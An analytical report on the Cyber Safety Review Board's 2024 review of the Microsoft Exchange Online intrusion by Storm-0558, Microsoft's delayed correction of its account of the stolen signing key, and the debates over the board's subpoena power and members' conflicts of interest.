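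## The Microsoft Exchange Online review, 2023 to 2024

For its third review, the board investigated one security failure at Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers with ties to the Chinese government read email that Microsoft stored for 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. Mayorkas gave the case to the board that August and also asked it to examine how cloud providers, which run computing and storage for others over the internet, verify their users' identities.

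The board dated its report March 20, 2024, and Homeland Security published it on April 2, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* (2024). Twelve members took part, not including Adkins, who worked for Microsoft's competitor Google. Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator served as deputy chair.

### How the hackers opened the mailboxes

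When someone signs in to an online service, the provider's identity system usually issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user to other parts of the service. The system signs each token with a secret called a signing key. An email service checks the signature and, if it is valid, opens the mailbox without asking for a password. Anyone who steals the key can make tokens in other people's names.

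The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had such a key. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and had meant to retire it in March 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains why the key still worked in 2023. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, then stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had automated the job for business accounts but not for consumer accounts, and nothing alerted its staff to old keys.

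Even so, a consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. Microsoft described what went wrong in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). In September 2018 it began publishing a single list of the details needed to check consumer and business signatures, so that an application could accept both kinds of account. Developers then also had to check which kind of key had signed a token, but the code Microsoft gave them checked only the signature. When Microsoft's own mail engineers moved to the shared list in 2022, they assumed that the code made both checks. The mail system therefore accepted a consumer key for business and government accounts, and the hackers could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations.

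They used this access selectively. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, the State Department's top official for East Asia, and Don Bacon, a congressman on the Armed Services Committee. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several of the victims there were preparing for Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing that June.

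### The log that the State Department had paid for

The State Department discovered the intrusion after its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail on June 15, 2023. The next day, an alert the staff had built, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert used the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes. Staff had identified which programs normally read the department's mail, and the alert flagged anything that did not match. It had given false alarms before, and this activity could have been harmless. The staff rated it as a moderate problem, investigated anyway, and contacted Microsoft that day.

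At the time, Microsoft supplied this log only to customers with a premium licence. The State Department had bought one, but few, if any, of the other victims had.

On June 23, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken its data two days earlier. Logs that Microsoft provided afterwards showed that they had first got in on June 6. Commerce could not check its own past records, because Microsoft had not collected them for customers without the licence. Microsoft turned on the fuller logging for the department, but it captured only activity from then on. Victims in Britain also lacked the log, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

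CISA tested what the log would have revealed. It could not forge a token without the stolen key, but it copied the rest of the method on a test account and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries. Even a skilled security team would have needed the log to write an alert like the State Department's, but having it would not have been enough. The board heard that few organizations studied the log in detail because it is so large, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

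Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. On its early advice, British investigators spent two days gathering victims' devices, which turned out to be pointless. On June 26 Microsoft realized that the hackers' tokens carried a valid Microsoft signature, although its identity system had not issued them. The board dates Microsoft's cancellation of the stolen key to June 24, two days before the company understood how the hackers were using it, and does not explain this order of events.

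The date of the first break-in is uncertain too. Microsoft put it at May 15, but standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days, and the board heard that the hackers may have started earlier.

Many victims could learn of the break-in only from Microsoft, and some took its warnings for spam. Bacon received an email telling him to change his password and thought it looked fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link, and about a month later the FBI told him that someone had got into his account. The FBI eventually notified every account owner it had identified.

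### From the errors to the verdict

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft had allowed it to succeed. It also found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

To show that the intrusion was preventable, the board asked what would have happened without each error. If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, finished automating the process, or set an alarm for old keys, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. If the mail system had rejected consumer keys, the hackers could not have reached any government department or business. If Microsoft had looked for tokens that did not match those its own system makes, it could probably have stopped the intrusion or found it without the State Department's help. This part of the argument is strong because each step concerns a specific mechanism that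 another engineer could check.

The board then asked whether it was reasonable to expect these precautions. It spoke with all the major American cloud providers and reported that several had designed their systems in ways that would make this kind of attack harder.

| Provider | What it does | Why it would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Records the tokens it issues, where possible, and checks incoming ones against the record; replaces keys automatically where possible | A forged token has no matching record, and a stolen key soon expires |
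| Amazon Web Services | Signs each request separately, with a key derived for a narrow purpose | A signature authorizes only one specific action |
| Oracle | Gives each customer its own pair of keys for signing requests | A thief who steals one customer's key cannot use it on the others |

The major cloud providers had reason to expect this kind of attack after 2009, when hackers broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. The hackers tried to find out how companies managed the keys behind their login systems. Google later linked the group responsible to at least one entity tied to Storm-0558. The board found that the other major providers had worked to redesign their systems against this threat, but that Microsoft had not made it enough of a priority.

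The board based its comparison on descriptions the companies gave in meetings. Some of these companies compete directly with Microsoft, and the board did not report testing any of the controls. It recommended eight technical safeguards and noted that at least one major provider used each of them. This shows that the safeguards are practical, but not that any provider had all eight. The board therefore measured Microsoft against the best parts of several systems. That seems fair for deciding whether the attack was preventable, since one working safeguard might have been enough to stop it, but it is less useful for judging how Microsoft ranked overall.

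The verdict on culture rested on seven grounds. The errors, the comparison, and Microsoft's failure to detect the theft itself were three of them. The board added the following:

- In 2020 Microsoft bought a company called Affirmed Networks and gave one of its engineers access to the corporate network, without noticing that the engineer's laptop was already compromised. Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's network that way in 2021.
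- Microsoft left a mistaken public account of the theft uncorrected for months.
- Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that a different group, which the US government has linked to Russian intelligence, had read its corporate email. It later added that the group had reached some of its source code.
- Microsoft's products are so widely used that the company has to meet the highest standards.

The board acknowledged that any one of the failings might be understandable, but argued that together they indicated Microsoft had put too little weight on security. The decision to stop replacing keys is probably the board's best example. Microsoft abandoned the process after it caused an outage, and two years later still had nothing in its place.

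Some of the other grounds are weaker. The board had not investigated the Russian intrusion, which was outside its remit. The importance of Microsoft's products is a good reason to expect more of the company, but it is not evidence about how its employees behave. The Exchange report comes much closer than the first two reports to the step-by-step account that Wheeler wanted, but it leaves out who decided to stop replacing the keys, what they knew about the risk, and whether anyone objected.

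### Microsoft's account of the lost key

Nobody outside the hacking group is known to have found out how it got the key. Microsoft's public explanation of how that happened became part of the criticism of the company.

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced that it had concluded its technical investigation. It said the system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, which contained the key because of a software fault. Staff then moved the crash dump from a protected network to the corporate network to study the crash, and scanning tools did not detect the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to the crash dump. Microsoft no longer had logs that would show the theft, but called theft through this account "the most probable mechanism". It presented the earlier steps, including the key's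 presence in the crash dump, as findings.

In fact, Microsoft had not found any crash dump containing the key, as the board learned when it interviewed the company in November 2023. Microsoft said it had realized soon after publishing the post that parts of it were inaccurate, but was still discussing whether to publish a correction. It also told the board that it considered the errors "not material".

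The board disagreed and asked Microsoft, in several rounds of written questions, whether it would correct the post. In one reply, Microsoft said that describing its deliberations "would entail disclosure of attorney-client privileged information". On March 5, 2024, it wrote that it would publish an update in the near future, and it did so on March 12, eight days before the date on the board's report and more than six months after the original post.

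Microsoft placed the correction above the old text. It acknowledged that it had not found a crash dump containing the key, and it changed two other details. It now said the software fault had affected whether a crash dump could leave the protected network, not whether it could contain the key. The post had also implied that moving the material was standard practice. Microsoft now said it was not, though its rules at the time had not forbidden it. The company's "leading hypothesis" was still that an operational error had let the key out and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account.

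This is hard to reconcile with the board's account, in which Microsoft had come to think the crash-dump theory was no more likely than others. The company was investigating 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider stealing the key to a quantum computer breaking the encryption, and had no direct evidence connecting the 2021 break-in to the theft.

The error mattered because customers were using the post to judge their own risk. A provider that doesn't know how hackers got in can't be sure that it has closed the route or that they took nothing else. The board could not rule out that the hackers had obtained other keys or sensitive data.

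Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the delay was the part of the report that had surprised him most. According to the transcript in Gabby Miller's *House Committee Hearing to Assess Microsoft's Cybersecurity Shortfalls* (2024), his staff had told him that the change of theory gave customers nothing "useful or actionable". Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, said he did not accept that answer as "thoroughly honest". Smith later conceded that Microsoft had updated the post "at least one time too few".

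The board did not find out how or when the hackers got the key either. It believed Microsoft had cooperated fully and answered its questions as well as the company could. With a subpoena, the board might have learned more about the company's decisions, but it could not have obtained logs that no longer existed.

### The recommendations

The board made 25 recommendations. Smith counted 16 that applied to Microsoft, four aimed at the company specifically and 12 at cloud providers in general. Most of the other nine were for federal agencies.

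| Addressed to | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 4 | Publish a plan for security reforms, with dates, and have the chief executive and directors oversee it; consider putting off new features; stop charging extra for security logs |
| Cloud providers | 12 | Replace keys often and automatically; log all access to keys; report attacks by suspected state hackers; correct significant errors promptly; make warnings to victims easier to recognize |
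| Government and others | 9 | Check each year which safeguards the major providers use, and publish the results; re-examine old approvals of cloud services |

The board recommended that providers keep logs of access to a key while the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, which directly addresses the missing evidence. It said providers should give customers logs of all access to their business data at no extra charge, and keep those logs for at least six months. They should also publicly register flaws in their own systems, including those that customers do not have to fix.

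One of the board's recommendations to the government would have had CISA repeat the comparison of providers every year. CISA would ask the main providers to federal agencies which safeguards they had adopted, and would say publicly if a company refused to answer. The board also wanted the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves cloud services for government use, to be able to call in experts for a special review of an approved service and to require better logs as a condition of approval.

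The advice to put off new features had a precedent within Microsoft. In 2002 Bill Gates emailed all employees, telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding a feature. The board quoted the email and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos".

### Microsoft's response

Smith's written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (2024), accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, apologized to the people affected, and promised to act on all 16 recommendations. Microsoft also invited CISA to its headquarters for a technical briefing on its progress.

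Smith described the Secure Future Initiative, to which Microsoft had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. The company had put deputy security chiefs in its engineering teams, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had taken personal responsibility for security. Smith told the committee that a third of the individual-performance part of the annual bonus for Microsoft's 16 most senior people would depend only on cybersecurity. Every employee would also have to discuss security at a performance review twice a year.

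Smith was less accommodating about who had found the intrusion. When Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the State Department had found it, Smith replied that "that's the way it should work", because no single organization can see everything. Thompson answered that the government was paying Microsoft to find such problems. Smith's general point is reasonable, but the State Department could find the intrusion only because it had paid extra for the log. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described him as accepting responsibility at times and deflecting criticism at others.

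By then Microsoft had agreed to keep logs for six months and give them to all its business customers at no extra cost. Smith said he wished it had done so sooner. The company had announced free logging in the summer of 2023, before the board began its interviews, so the board deserves little credit for the original decision. Microsoft had also launched the Secure Future Initiative before the report, in November 2023, though Smith said the company expanded it afterward.

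### Evidence since 2024

Microsoft has reported several changes that correspond to the errors in the 2023 attack. In *Securing our future* (2025), it stated that it had moved the keys for consumer and business accounts into specialized secure hardware and now replaced them automatically. A single set of code checked 90% of the tokens from its business identity system for its own applications, which should make it harder for one team to forget a check. Its engineering teams were also adopting a rule to keep security logs for at least two years.

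These changes would have made the 2023 attack much harder, but they do not show how it happened. The same progress report refers only to the methods "we suspect the actor used".

The overall programme is unfinished. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that, of 28 objectives, five were nearly complete and 11 had progressed significantly. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three as having met their target, three as near completion and 12 as having progressed significantly. Microsoft defines these categories itself and revises the work as threats change, so the two counts may not be fully comparable. They suggest steady progress, but not the "rapid and substantial" kind the board had called for.

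Other figures look better. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that strong login protection that resists fake login pages covered 99.97% of combinations of users and devices by July 2026. The April 2025 figure was 92%, but it measured employee accounts instead. In September 2026, company leaders said they were seeing results, according to Geller's *Accountability, oversight and AI* (2026). Almost all of this evidence comes from Microsoft, and most of it counts safeguards installed rather than whether fewer attacks succeed, which is much harder to measure.

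Independent evidence is thinner and more mixed. Joyce, who took part in the review, credited Microsoft with "significant effort" to replace ageing technology and improve its basic security. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, an article on the technology site Thurrott, said the firm seemed sincere but noted that it had not halted development of its main products, which it had done two decades earlier. The board had asked Microsoft only to consider delaying features. Nadella did tell employees to choose security when it conflicted with another priority. Yet in May 2024, the month after the board's report came out, Microsoft announced Recall, which regularly saves pictures of a user's screen. It changed its plans for Recall after security and privacy experts objected.

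Government reviewers also had trouble assessing GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service. ProPublica used internal memos and interviews to investigate how FedRAMP came to approve it. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quoted the central finding, that poor documentation had left the reviewers with a "lack of confidence" in judging the system's security. They approved it anyway, with a warning to agencies that might buy it. ProPublica also found that Microsoft had for years used staff in China and other countries to help maintain cloud systems for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce Departments. After an earlier article on similar work for the Pentagon, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems.

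All of this concerns other parts of the business, so it doesn't show that the repairs to the signing keys have failed. But it suggests the board was right to look beyond the keys. Microsoft may have fixed the particular weaknesses fairly well, but the evidence is not good enough to judge how far its culture has changed.

### Why this report had more effect

The Log4j and Lapsus$ reports gave advice to thousands of organizations, and most of them could ignore it without anyone noticing. In the Exchange report, the board named one company, described specific decisions, and recommended practices that its competitors already used. The House Committee on Homeland Security could then question Microsoft's president about each finding. The hearing's title quoted the board's phrase "a cascade of security failures", and the committee's *Microsoft President Testifies on Past Security Failures, Accountability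 Measures* (2024) presents the hearing as an examination of the company's security culture.

This review was also a better test of voluntary cooperation than the earlier ones. Microsoft had a lot to lose and still answered the board's questions, which the Harvard workshop had thought companies were unlikely to do. But Microsoft sells a lot to the federal government, so it had more reason than most companies to cooperate.

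The corrected blog post is probably the clearest effect of the review. Microsoft published the correction only after repeated questions from the Board, which had access to Microsoft's investigators, knew enough to see the problem, and was going to publish a report. A journalist or a customer could have asked the same questions, but could not easily have known that the original account was wrong.

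The report had this force even though it made no finding on whether Microsoft had broken a law or owed anyone money. But a public verdict that a company's culture is inadequate can hurt its reputation and sales, and a company might reasonably fear that almost as much as a fine. No-fault review may be easier to promise to a volunteer project such as Log4j than to a large company whose customers are deciding whether to renew their contracts.

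The board's method would suit an AI agent incident at a single developer. Investigators could establish which safeguards failed, ask other developers what they do, and work out which of those practices would have stopped the agent. They should also check the developer's first public explanation against its records, and again some months later. Comparing developers would be less useful if they all had the same weakness. The board was fortunate that Microsoft's competitors had spent years preparing for this kind of attack. If no AI developer had yet learned to contain its agents reliably, investigators might compare one developer with the rest and conclude that it had done nothing unusual.

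## The dispute over subpoena power

The board could ask anyone for documents, written answers or an interview, but no company had to reply. Lying to the board might have been a crime under the general federal law against false statements, but a company that didn't reply risked only embarrassment. That risk was small in the Lapsus$ review because the board left some victims unnamed.

In its October 2022 self-assessment, the Cyber Safety Review Board compared itself to air-accident investigators, who cannot work without data from the crash scene. The Board expected to use subpoenas rarely and wanted strong protections for recipients. It attached a draft bill for Congress.

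### The 2023 proposal

Homeland Security released a legislative proposal in April 2023. That month, Mayorkas urged senators to put the board into law (Mitchell, 2023, *Mayorkas urges authorization of Cyber Safety Review Board*). Silvers told a security conference that the department wanted authorized funding and a subpoena power that would, in The Record's words, "compel victims to speak honestly" (*DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*).

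The Department of Homeland Security's draft would have given the board permanent staff and up to 20 members, split almost evenly between officials and outsiders. The board could have started a review by a two-thirds vote, without waiting for the President or the Secretary.

The chair would have had to ask for the information before the board could consider a subpoena. If the chair found the response deficient, two-thirds of the federal members voting would have had to approve a subpoena for documents or testimony. They would have had to consider whether the board could get the information another way, how much it mattered to the review, and whether a subpoena would disrupt the work of regulators, police, diplomats or intelligence agencies. Private members could have recommended a subpoena but could not have joined the deliberations or voted. If the recipient still refused, the Attorney General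 could have sued, and a court could have punished continued refusal as contempt.

Even with this power, the board could not have subpoenaed any federal, state, local or tribal government body. The President can order federal agencies to cooperate, but a state agency could still have refused.

The draft would also have given legal protections to anything a company handed over voluntarily, including in answer to the chair's first request, but not to subpoenaed material. A company that expected a subpoena would therefore have had a good reason to answer that request.

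Congress did not pass the proposal. In January 2024 a Senate committee was still considering what powers to give the board, according to The Washington Times (2024). The board had no subpoena power when the department dismissed its members a year later.

### How the NTSB combines compulsion and protection

The NTSB can compel evidence, but federal law bars litigants from using any part of its reports as evidence in a lawsuit seeking damages over the accident. Without this rule, lawyers could read the agency's probable-cause finding to a jury, and airlines might treat every investigation as the start of a lawsuit.

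People can still sue and use much of what the agency found. The rule keeps the agency's own report, including its view of the cause, out of court, but courts can admit its investigators' separate factual reports. The agency also publishes its evidence, so the facts generally become public.

Herr (2024), in *Testimony of Dr. Trey Herr*, wanted Congress to give the cyber board a similar subpoena power. He noted that the NTSB's findings do not replace discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit gets evidence from the other. Homeland Security's draft copied the rule on damages suits almost word for word.

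### The January 2024 hearing

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked the three witnesses what obstacles the board had faced without subpoena power, and whether it needed that power. In the transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, none of them cited a specific refusal to cooperate that had damaged a review. They disagreed mainly about what kind of body could be trusted with the power.

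Wheeler thought the board, as it was then set up, "absolutely should not have subpoena power". Other companies could see subpoenas from its industry members as anti-competitive, and subpoenas from its government members could look like indirect regulation. She wanted Congress to create an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators, which she thought should certainly be able to compel evidence.

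She wanted the board to have the power to compel evidence because of her own work. During one incident, a lawyer had told her to "shut up" while she was trying to stop data from leaking. She believed the real answers were usually "about three layers deeper" than what companies were giving the board. She acknowledged that this was only as far as she knew, and she had not seen the board's evidence.

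Herr called the subpoena a basic tool of investigation, especially where a company has profits to protect. He stressed that the board's subpoena power, like the NTSB's, would not be tied to a criminal case or a regulator. He argued in his written testimony that the board could not otherwise get information from companies "or branches of government" that declined to help. He also called the department's conditions for issuing a subpoena reasonable, although its draft would not have let the board subpoena any branch of government.

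Miller made three objections on behalf of the technology industry. First, he argued that the request was premature because CISA was still writing the rules for the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The law requires companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but the duty depends on rules defining which companies and incidents it covers. Miller wanted to see what companies would have to disclose before Congress added another power.

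Miller (2024) went further, arguing in *Written Testimony of John S. Miller* that the board would need no subpoena power of its own if it reviewed only the companies and incidents covered by CIRCIA. That law already lets CISA subpoena a company that fails to report.

Herr replied that a CIRCIA report is like the label on a folder, while the board would investigate what was inside. This seems right. In the Exchange case, Microsoft needed ten days to identify the forged tokens, so a report filed after 72 hours would probably have given the wrong cause. CIRCIA requires companies to update their reports, but even an accurate update need not explain why a company had left an old key working for two years. The law would be more useful for helping a board learn which incidents had happened.

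Miller's second objection was that subpoenas would make CISA more adversarial toward companies that share information with it voluntarily. There was little evidence either way. Congress had given CISA subpoena power under CIRCIA in 2022, and Miller himself wrote that CISA still led partnerships with industry successfully. But the reporting rules were unfinished, so companies had not yet experienced that power. As Miller acknowledged, the objection also applied mainly to a board housed in CISA. It would be much weaker against the separate agency Wheeler wanted.

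The third objection was that members from private companies would be helping to subpoena their competitors. Miller thought this would look bad even if those members had no vote. The draft barred members from matters in which their employers had a financial interest, but other private members could presumably have read whatever a subpoena produced. Wheeler shared this concern, so her and Miller's views of the existing board were closer than their opposite answers on subpoenas suggest.

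Miller's alternative was to try incentives first, such as limited protection from lawsuits, and to consider compulsion only if they failed.

### What the protections would cost

Miller's member companies wanted broader protections than Homeland Security had offered. They wanted the same protections for everything the board acquired, whether or not by subpoena.

| Use of the material | Draft law, if given voluntarily | Draft law, if subpoenaed | Industry's request, in either case |
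| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Board could withhold it where other law allowed | Exempt |
| Lawsuits | No use of the submission as evidence | No special protection | No use |
| Regulation | No enforcement based on it alone, but agencies could draw on it when writing security rules | No special protection | No use, including in enforcement |

Companies had reason to ask for protections. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, and Miller cited the case as an example of the new legal risks. A company worried about such a case will probably tell its engineers to say as little as possible. Wheeler's story about the lawyer suggests that protections might get engineers to talk as effectively as a subpoena would.

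The draft would have put people harmed by a breach at some disadvantage in court. They could still have sued and demanded the company's original emails and logs, because the protection did not cover records that already existed for other reasons. But they could not have used the company's explanation to the board, which might have been needed to understand those records. For example, Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that its public account of the stolen key was wrong. Under the draft, a customer suing Microsoft could not have used that submission as evidence. The customer could have read about it in the board's report and then sought internal emails on the subject, but could not have used the report itself in a damages suit.

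Regulators would have had to find an independent source for facts that a company had volunteered to the board, which could have been slow, or impossible if nobody else knew them. The draft allowed agencies to use the information when they wrote security rules, but industry's request, read literally, would have prohibited that too. A regulator could still have acted on the board's published recommendations, as the FCC did after the Lapsus$ review, but it would have had less evidence to justify a rule.

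The public-records exemption would have kept readers of a report like the one on Lapsus$ from requesting what an unnamed company had told the board. Both the draft and industry's request would have made the board much more secretive in this respect than the NTSB, which keeps a public file.

Extending the protections to subpoenaed material would also have weakened companies' reason to cooperate early. Herr thought that protecting only what companies gave voluntarily "cleverly" encouraged disclosure. If subpoenaed material had the same protection, a company could wait for a subpoena and lose little except the board's goodwill. Homeland Security's version seems better.

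### What a subpoena would have changed

For the Log4j review, the board met nearly 40 organizations and sent written requests to 60, with some overlap. Most replied at least in part. A subpoena could probably have reached eight of the nine that did not. Among them, VMware might have had the most useful evidence, because attackers were targeting its servers. Sonatype, a software company, also did not reply, but the board used its published figures on Log4j downloads. The others, including a hospital group and a maker of laboratory equipment, might have added little to what the board heard from similar organizations.

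Subpoena power would have done little to fill the larger gaps. The ninth organization was BoundaryX, the Chinese company that had posted the screenshot of an attack. A US court would have had great difficulty making it answer, and could not realistically have forced a Chinese ministry to say whether it had punished Alibaba. A subpoena also could not have produced good figures on attacks, because many organizations did not collect them, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

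Miller wrote that several of his members had wanted to offer the board their views on Log4j but had struggled to contact it. With so few staff, the board would also have found it hard to enforce subpoenas in court or to read everything they brought in.

Subpoena power would probably have helped the Lapsus$ review more than the board's other reviews. Internal records from even one or two of the victims that refused to take part might have let the board explain why their help desks and suppliers were so easy to fool. But subpoenaing crime victims might have made others less willing to come forward, and the board could not have subpoenaed victims it did not know about. BeInCrypto quoted the report as describing "chronic underreporting", a problem that CIRCIA addresses more directly than subpoena power would.

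The Cyber Safety Review Board was satisfied with Microsoft's cooperation in the Exchange review, so a subpoena would have mattered less there. A subpoena might have produced internal emails about the decision to stop replacing the signing keys, but not the missing logs.

Subpoena power might not have revealed much about Microsoft's delay in correcting its blog post either. The company had cited attorney-client privilege, which a subpoena does not normally override. The draft's protections might have worked better, because they would have let a company show the board privileged documents without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. Microsoft would have had less reason to refuse, though it might have done so anyway.

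The three reviews are a somewhat biased test of whether the board needed subpoena power, because the officials who chose the cases knew that it could not compel anyone. Herr said this might be one reason the board never reviewed SolarWinds, though he called it speculation, and Silvers gave other reasons. If the government was instead avoiding embarrassment, as Wyden feared and Herr also suggested, the proposed subpoena power would not have helped, because it exempted government bodies.

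On this evidence, subpoena power would have helped the board but not transformed its work. It might have had more effect on companies that never received a subpoena, because they would have known that refusing to cooperate could lead to court action. That effect is hard to measure and would depend on the board having enough staff and independence to make the threat believable.

In an AI agent incident, a subpoena might reach more of the important evidence than it could have in the Log4j case. The developer often runs the agent on its own computers and may have a record of the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions. If the developer never saved that record, or deleted it before anyone asked, investigators would have the same problem as with Microsoft's missing logs. Homeland Security's draft partly addressed this by letting the board use an existing legal procedure to make online service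 providers preserve records they already hold. The subpoena clauses in the 2026 bills would also be of limited use without rules on what AI developers must keep.

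## Conflicts of interest and independence

Some of the opposition to subpoenas was about who sat on the board. Critics used the term "conflict of interest" for several problems that need different remedies. A member's employer might compete or do business with the company under review. An official might have to judge a failure to which their own agency contributed. The administration also chose the cases and the members, so it could steer the board away from subjects that would embarrass it. Recusal can remove a Google employee from a case about Microsoft, but removing the government from a case about government email is much harder, and recusal doesn't change who picks the cases.

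### Who sat on the board

Homeland Security's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* allowed up to 20 members, but no more than 16 took part in any review. Each of the board's reports lists the members who took part. They included eight officials in the Log4j review, nine in the Lapsus$ review and eight in the Exchange review. The officials represented agencies with reserved seats, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), as well as Homeland Security, the White House budget office and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The table lists the other members, along with Kemba Walden, who moved from Microsoft into government during the first review.

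| Member | Employer | Log4j | Lapsus$ | Exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heather Adkins | Google | Deputy chair | Deputy chair | Recused |
| Dmitri Alperovitch | Silverado Policy Accelerator | Yes | Yes | Deputy chair |
| Jerry Davis | Gryphon X, then Truist Bank | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Katie Moussouris | Luta Security | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Chris Novak | Verizon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
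| Tony Sager | Center for Internet Security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kemba Walden | Microsoft, then the Office of the National Cyber Director | Yes | Yes, as an official | Not listed |
| Wendi Whitmore | Palo Alto Networks | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

Half of these people worked for large technology, telephone or security companies when they joined. None came from a university or from a group representing the people whose data hackers steal.

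### The recusal rules

Members from the private sector could not tell their employers what they learned in a review. They also had to list every asset, share and source of income, as Silvers explained in the podcast interview *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024). At the start of each review, the department's ethics lawyers checked every member for possible conflicts.

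CISA's published rules covered reviews of products made by a member's employer or its competitors, and reviews in which a member had a financial interest. Career ethics lawyers, who normally keep their jobs when the administration changes, decided who had to stand aside. A member could sit out only part of a review. CISA said it had procedures to protect the findings in such cases, but did not describe them.

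As written, these rules are fairly strict. Their main weakness is that outsiders could not see how the lawyers applied them. The member lists do not give reasons for absences or show whether any participant sat out a particular discussion.

### Who stood aside

Board members first recused themselves in the Exchange review, according to Herr's written testimony to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Silvers said that Adkins had stepped aside because Google competes directly with Microsoft, and that "a handful of other board members," whom he did not name, had done the same.

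The member lists slightly narrow down who stood aside. Of the seven private members who worked on the Lapsus$ review, Adkins, Moussouris and Whitmore are missing from the Exchange list. Moussouris and Whitmore may have recused themselves, but there is no public explanation for either absence. If "a handful" meant more than two, some officials must have stood aside as well. The FBI and CISA sent different people to the Exchange review, but that could have been ordinary turnover.

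The recusals left only four private members, so government officials made up two-thirds of the group that judged Microsoft. None of the four worked for a major cloud provider. Silvers thought the board had enough depth to manage without the recused members, and the quality of the report supports his view. But the board still relied on Microsoft's competitors, including Google, for its comparison of cloud providers.

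Alperovitch, who replaced Adkins as deputy chair, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with parts of Microsoft's business. The first two reports mentioned his role as co-founder beside his name, but the Exchange report left it out because it gave only current affiliations. CrowdStrike was also among the 20 organizations the board consulted. None of this shows that Alperovitch had a conflict, since he had left the company and the ethics lawyers would have seen his finances, but readers had no way to check whether he did.

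A similar question about the Lapsus$ review attracted less attention. The review faulted phone companies over SIM swapping, and Novak, a managing director at Verizon, took part in it. The Cyber Safety Review Board also lists Verizon among the companies that briefed it. It is unclear whether Novak sat out the discussions about phone companies.

The board still gave carriers demanding advice. It wanted them to let customers lock their accounts against SIM swaps, make some people wait up to 24 hours for a new SIM, and consider dropping dealers that did nothing about fraud. It is hard to see any sign that Verizon's presence softened the report, although outsiders don't know what the board considered and left out.

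### The case against industry members

Wheeler told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that if the NTSB worked like the Cyber Safety Review Board, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the chief pilot at Boeing and the chief revenue officer of Delta Air Lines would investigate plane crashes. She liked and respected many of the board's members, but all of them had other jobs. She doubted that they had the time or freedom to investigate properly, and thought they would bring their employers' concerns into the board's work.

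Her comparison puts the regulator, the manufacturer and a customer on the same panel. The Exchange review was less conflicted than that, because Microsoft had no employee on the board by then and the member from its best-known competitor had withdrawn from the review. The comparison fits the Log4j review better, because Google and Microsoft were dealing with the flaw in their own businesses while their employees helped to review it. But nobody sold Log4j, so the members had less to gain from blaming or protecting its makers.

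The technology companies Miller represented disagreed about having industry members on the board. Some argued that security firms see attacks worldwide and could tell the board things it would not otherwise learn. Others worried that the few companies with seats might use them against competitors, or might appear to. Miller asked for clear processes for choosing members and for recusal, which both groups could accept, and did not try to settle the disagreement.

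By March 2025, Homeland Security had dismissed the board's members and was considering a new board. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the department that month and asked for a review of the board's structure first. MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board* dates the letter March 13, and the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board’s Efficacy* (2025) quotes much of it.

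Garbarino argued that part-time members could not really set aside their employers' interests. Because CISA's director appointed the members, Garbarino thought people in industry might "curry favor" with the director to get a seat, and then investigate their competitors. Congress and the public could not see how the department chose members or decided on recusals, so there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest". He thought companies might refuse to share information with a board that included their competitors, and he opposed subpoena power while these concerns remained.

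The claim about a missing mechanism is wrong if taken literally, because CISA had published recusal rules more than a year earlier and Adkins had recused herself under them. But Garbarino is right that nobody outside the department could hold the department to account for how it used the rules. He also has a point about appointments, since thousands of people meet the published requirements, which were that members be US citizens, be able to get a security clearance and bring relevant expertise.

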